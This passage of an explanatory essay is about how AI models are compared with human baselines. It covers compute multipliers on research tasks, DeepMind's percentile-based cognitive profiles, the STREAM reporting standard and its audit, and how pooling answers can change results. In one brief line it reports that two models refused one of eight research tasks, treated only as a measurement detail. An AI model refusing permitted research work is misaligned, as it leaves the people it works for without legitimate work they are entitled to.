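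At least two experts tried each task, and the best attempt became the human baseline. The main result is a compute multiplier, which is the computing time the expert's run needed to reach a given score divided by the time the model's run needed. If the expert's run takes 40 hours and the model's takes 20, the multiplier is 2.

| Model | Compute multiplier | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15 to 4.37 |
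| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.68 | 0.76 to 3.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 0.45 to 1.78 |
| o1 | 0.07 | 0.03 to 0.14 |

Only Opus 5.5 is clearly above 1 here. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 refused one of the eight tasks, but leaving that task out for everyone, including the experts, barely changed their results.

The best of several expert attempts is harder to beat than a typical one. If a model is exactly as good as the *n* experts and any difference on a task is luck, the model and each expert are equally likely to score highest, so the model's chance of beating all the experts is 1/(*n* + 1). The last column below assumes that scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20.

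| Experts who try the task | Chance that an equally good model beats them all | Average score of the best expert |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 100 |
| 2 | 33% | 111 |
| 3 | 25% | 117 |

If each of the 24 experts took one task, there were three per task on average. A model as good as a typical expert would then beat the best expert on about two of the eight tasks, compared with four if it faced only one expert per task. Opus 5.5 is therefore probably more than 2.3 times as efficient as a typical expert. For instance, if three experts would need 10, 20 and 40 hours to reach the same score, a model 2.3 times as efficient as the best of them would be 4.6 times as efficient as the middle one.

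Jaffe and Sherburn used the best human attempt at each task, but ran each model six times per task and averaged the multipliers. This demanding test for the model makes the claim that Opus 5.5 beat the experts more convincing. But the best of two or three attempts is still well short of the best that people can do. The 95% interval reflects the choice of tasks and the variation between a model's runs, but it doesn't seem to account for which experts happened to take part. One or two more experts per task could have raised the human baseline noticeably.

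The comparison with the experts is also partly indirect. Once a model passes the expert's final score, the basic calculation doesn't count any further improvement. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare the newest models with Claude Opus 5.0, then convert the figures using Opus 5.0's result against the experts. If Opus 5.0 were 1.15 times as efficient as the experts and a newer model were twice as efficient as Opus 5.0, the newer model would be rated 2.3 times as efficient as the experts. An error in Opus 5.0's result against the experts would carry over to every model that depends on it, as in ForecastBench's chain from the 2024 superforecasters to current models.

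Progress on these tasks tends to slow down, so a small lead in score can save a lot of computing time. A multiplier of 2.3 therefore doesn't mean that the model's results were 2.3 times as good. For example, an expert might take ten hours to get 90% of the way to a final score and another 30 to get the rest. A model that reached the same score in ten hours would have a multiplier of 4, even if it ended only slightly ahead. Measured by final score, models' performance relative to the experts has doubled every 14.6 months, while the compute multiplier has doubled every three months since December 2025.

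The budgets were equal in computing time, but an average run cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with an expert, so one expert attempt cost as much as about 32 runs of the model. Picking the best of those 32 would be fairly easy, because each solution gets a practice score before the final one. A comparison at equal cost would favour the model even more, and would matter to someone deciding whether to hire a researcher or rent a model.

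The experts were still better at telling a real improvement from noise. In the transcripts Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a gain was real. The experts weren't more original, though. None of the final solutions Jaffe and Sherburn classified, human or AI, contained a component new to the research literature.

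TasteVal's tasks also give quick and reliable feedback, which real research often lacks. For four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method and the practice scores from the models. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although the drop wasn't statistically significant with so few tasks. The experts had worked with the scores visible, so the 0.54 comes from comparing a model without feedback to people who had it. Without feedback, the experts would probably also have done worse, and the model might have kept its narrow lead.

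## Two proposed standards for human baselines

In the cases so far, evaluators decided for themselves which people to use and how to score them. Two proposals would make human baselines more uniform. Google DeepMind's proposal would compare every AI system with the same kind of people. Under STREAM, the standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, evaluators can choose which people to use but should describe them. Neither proposal specifies whether to pool people's answers, a choice that can reverse the result.

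### The same people for every test

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, which a Google DeepMind team released in March 2026, divides cognition into ten faculties, such as memory, attention, reasoning and social cognition. Evaluators would test an AI system on a range of private tasks for each faculty and give the same tasks to a large sample of adults.

The adults would be demographically representative, except that all would have at least an upper secondary education (a high-school degree in the US). The DeepMind team wants to cover a wide range of human ability, but argues that real-world tasks require knowledge that people usually gain through formal education.

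People would get the same instructions, answer format and tools as the system. Matching the tools matters because the team wants to test each system with its built-in tools. If a system can search the internet during a history test, giving people a search engine too would make the comparison fairer, although the test would still measure search skill rather than memory.

Evaluators would then calculate the share of people that the system outperforms in each faculty. A system that beats 700 of 1,000 people at reasoning is at about the 70th percentile. The percentiles for the ten faculties make up the system's "cognitive profile". The DeepMind team would treat a score below the median in any faculty as a significant weakness.

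### What a percentile can and can't support

A percentile supports a claim such as "the system reasons better than 70% of adults with this education". It is less precise near the top. If a system beats 198 of 200 people, it is at the 99th percentile of the sample, but the 95% confidence interval for its percentile in the whole population runs from about the 96th to the 99.9th.

Ten percentiles are also harder to interpret than one. The DeepMind team writes that a system above the median in all ten faculties can match at least half of the sample. That is true for each faculty separately, but not for all ten at once. If every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, only one person in 11 would be below the median in all ten, so a system slightly above the median in each would outperform only about 9% of people in all ten.

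Even a very high percentile among adults is weak evidence of how a system compares with experts. In a country with 200 million adults who meet the education requirement, the top 1% is two million people, enough to include every virologist. If one adult in 10,000 is a virologist, about nine out of ten random samples of 1,000 people won't contain any. The DeepMind team acknowledges that no practical sample is likely to capture the full range of human ability, and wants further scrutiny of any system that reaches the 99th percentile in every faculty.

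A percentile also does not show how a system compares with an institution, because the sample consists of people working alone. For example, ranking the best model in Zöller's study among individual doctors could not have shown that the pooled answers of five doctors outperformed it.

*When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) describes a further gap between test scores and professional work. A benchmark measures a model's answers, while a law firm cares about what a product built on that model writes, which errors its lawyers catch and what happens to clients. Good evidence about one of these steps isn't necessarily evidence about the next. Some vendors advertised that the design of their legal research tools prevented invented information, but a later evaluation found such errors in more than 17% of queries. The DeepMind team also recommends testing a system in the specific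 job it will do.

### Objections to the sample and the faculties

The education requirement affects a model's percentile. Suppose 60% of adults meet it, and a model beats half of them and 80% of the other adults. The model is at the 50th percentile of DeepMind's proposed population and the 62nd percentile of all adults.

Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, argue that claims of "human-level" AI depend too much on which people happened to be tested, and would use the whole world population as the reference. They rate a question's difficulty as

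level = −log_B(*p*)

where *p* is the share of the world's people who would answer it correctly and B sets the size of each step. If B is 10, a question that 10% of people can answer is at level 1, and one that 1% can answer is at level 2.

Nobody has tested a representative sample of humanity, so Romero and colleagues ask a language model to estimate *p* from the scores of a smaller group and a description of its members. Their best methods had low errors when they predicted the results of a full test sample from a subgroup, but that is much easier than predicting the scores of people unlike anyone in the data. Using an AI's estimate of human ability to judge AI is also awkward. DeepMind's sample is narrower, but evaluators could recruit it.

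Another objection is that a system's percentile for a faculty such as memory depends on which tests evaluators include. Suppose a system is at the 99th percentile for recalling facts and the 20th for remembering a long conversation. If scores follow a bell curve and every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.5, averaging one test of each kind puts the system at the 80th percentile for memory. Averaging three fact tests and one conversation test puts it at the 97th.

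This matters more because tests of the same faculty may not give similar results for AI. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 54 openly available language models with people on 13 kinds of psychological task. Grouping the tasks by cognitive ability had no reliable predictive advantage over grouping them at random. These groups may differ from DeepMind's, so the result is a reason for caution about DeepMind's groups but doesn't refute them. The study also found that some models classified items accurately but always placed the same bet on their answers, which supports testing metacognition (knowledge of one's own thinking) separately from accuracy.

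A test may not measure the same thing in people and in models. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes an earlier study in which three language models took a standard personality questionnaire and tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite. Ability tests are less prone to this particular problem because they have right answers.

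Suitable tests are also scarce. When Google announced *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, it offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of the five faculties with the largest gaps in testing: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition.

### Describing the people instead of choosing them

STREAM has 28 criteria for reporting a test, and three of them apply when there is a human baseline. A report earns half a point for meeting a criterion's minimum and a full point for adding further details:

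| | Minimum | Added for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| The people | Number, field, and education or experience | How evaluators recruited them, and any likely bias |
| Their score | A suitable summary, such as the mean | Margin of error, and any important differences from the AI's test |
| Their working conditions | Time allowed and resources | Incentives and the time people actually spent |

If there is no human baseline, evaluators have to explain why and offer another reference point, such as the scores of earlier models. McCaslin and colleagues warn that comparing models only with each other can hide how capable they have all become.

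For full credit, evaluators must also justify their choice of human statistic, unless it is the mean or the same statistic they use for the model. They must therefore justify using the best expert's score if they compare it with the model's average. If they compare the experts' average with the model's best attempt, they don't have to justify the human figure, but they must disclose the repeated attempts and justify using the model's best score. McCaslin and colleagues want evaluators to use the same measure for humans and the model wherever possible, but no criterion requires evaluators to say how the mismatch affects the comparison.

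In the standard's invented sample text, experts average 62%. The model averages 47.3% under ordinary conditions, but reaches 63.7% when it has extra software and a larger computing budget and is scored on the best of five attempts. A developer could disclose everything and still choose which model score to put in the headline, and therefore whether the model appears to do better or worse than the experts.

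### What three companies disclosed

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, checked the safety reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM. All three auditors had helped write STREAM. The companies published their reports before the standard existed, so the audit shows what they reported by default. These reports were among the most detailed of their time, so typical practice was probably worse.

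The Gemini report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores with those of earlier Gemini models but not with human scores. When Reed and colleagues added published expert scores, the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The original report showed that Gemini had improved, but not that it had reached roughly expert level.

On the Virology Capabilities Test, the o3 and Opus 4 reports gave human scores but no labelled confidence intervals for the models, while the Gemini report gave the intervals but no human scores. A reader needs both to judge whether a model's lead could be due to chance.

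The question format was another problem. OpenAI used an easier version of the virology test, with one correct answer per question, and o3 scored 59% instead of the 44% it got on the standard version. The virologists had taken the standard version, so comparing their average with the 59% would inflate o3's lead from 22 points to 37. Reed and colleagues point out that their Gemini comparison has the same mismatch on this test.

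No later audit against STREAM seems to have appeared. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) lists STREAM among earlier frameworks and proposes a way to monitor public evaluation reports continuously by combining them with test results and information about each benchmark.

### "The model outperforms experts"

Suppose a developer claims that its model outperforms experts at planning laboratory experiments. The model scored 64% on 100 questions, and 15 biologists averaged 55%.

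To satisfy STREAM's criteria for human baselines and repeated attempts, the developer would have to add something like this:

> Fifteen biologists with doctorates, recruited from two universities, answered all 100 questions and averaged 55% (95% interval 49% to 61%). They had eight hours, typically spent six, and could search the web but not use AI. They earned bonuses for high scores. The model's 64% comes from a majority vote over five attempts.

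A reader could now ask whether biologists from two universities are typical, or whether the vote explains the model's lead.

DeepMind's framework would require a new study and a different claim:

> At problem solving, the model outperforms 98% of adults with at least an upper secondary education, who had the same instructions and tools.

The developer would need many more participants and a wider variety of tasks, since laboratory questions alone can't represent problem solving. It would also have to drop the word "experts" unless it reported a separate expert baseline.

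### Whether to pool, and how to match the two sides

Neither version of the claim shows how the biologists would have done as a group. Suppose the developer's data contain these results:

| | Biologists | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Average of single attempts | 55% | 58% |
| Majority vote of five | 68% | 64% |

The biologists gain more from voting because five people make more varied mistakes than five attempts by one model. The model scores higher than the biologists when both sides answer alone, but lower when both sides vote. Both comparisons treat the two sides alike, so requiring equal treatment wouldn't settle which comparison belongs in the headline. The developer's comparison, 64% against 55%, pools only the model's answers and gives the model its largest lead.

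STREAM would reveal the vote on the model's side, but it wouldn't require the developer to calculate the biologists' 68%. It also calls for the total number of participants, not the number who answered each question. If each biologist had answered only the questions in one specialty, there might have been too few answers to each question to pool.

DeepMind's framework always ranks people individually, but it counts an AI system as one test-taker even if that system calls on other AI systems. Microsoft's diagnostic system, which simulates a panel of five doctors, would therefore be ranked against people working alone. The requirement to give people the same tools wouldn't correct this imbalance unless colleagues counted as tools. Neither proposal specifies whether participants may confer.

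Evaluators who pooled both sides would still have to decide what makes the pools equal. Five people and five model attempts are equal in number but not in working time or cost. On research tasks like TasteVal's, matching costs would mean comparing one person with dozens of AI attempts.
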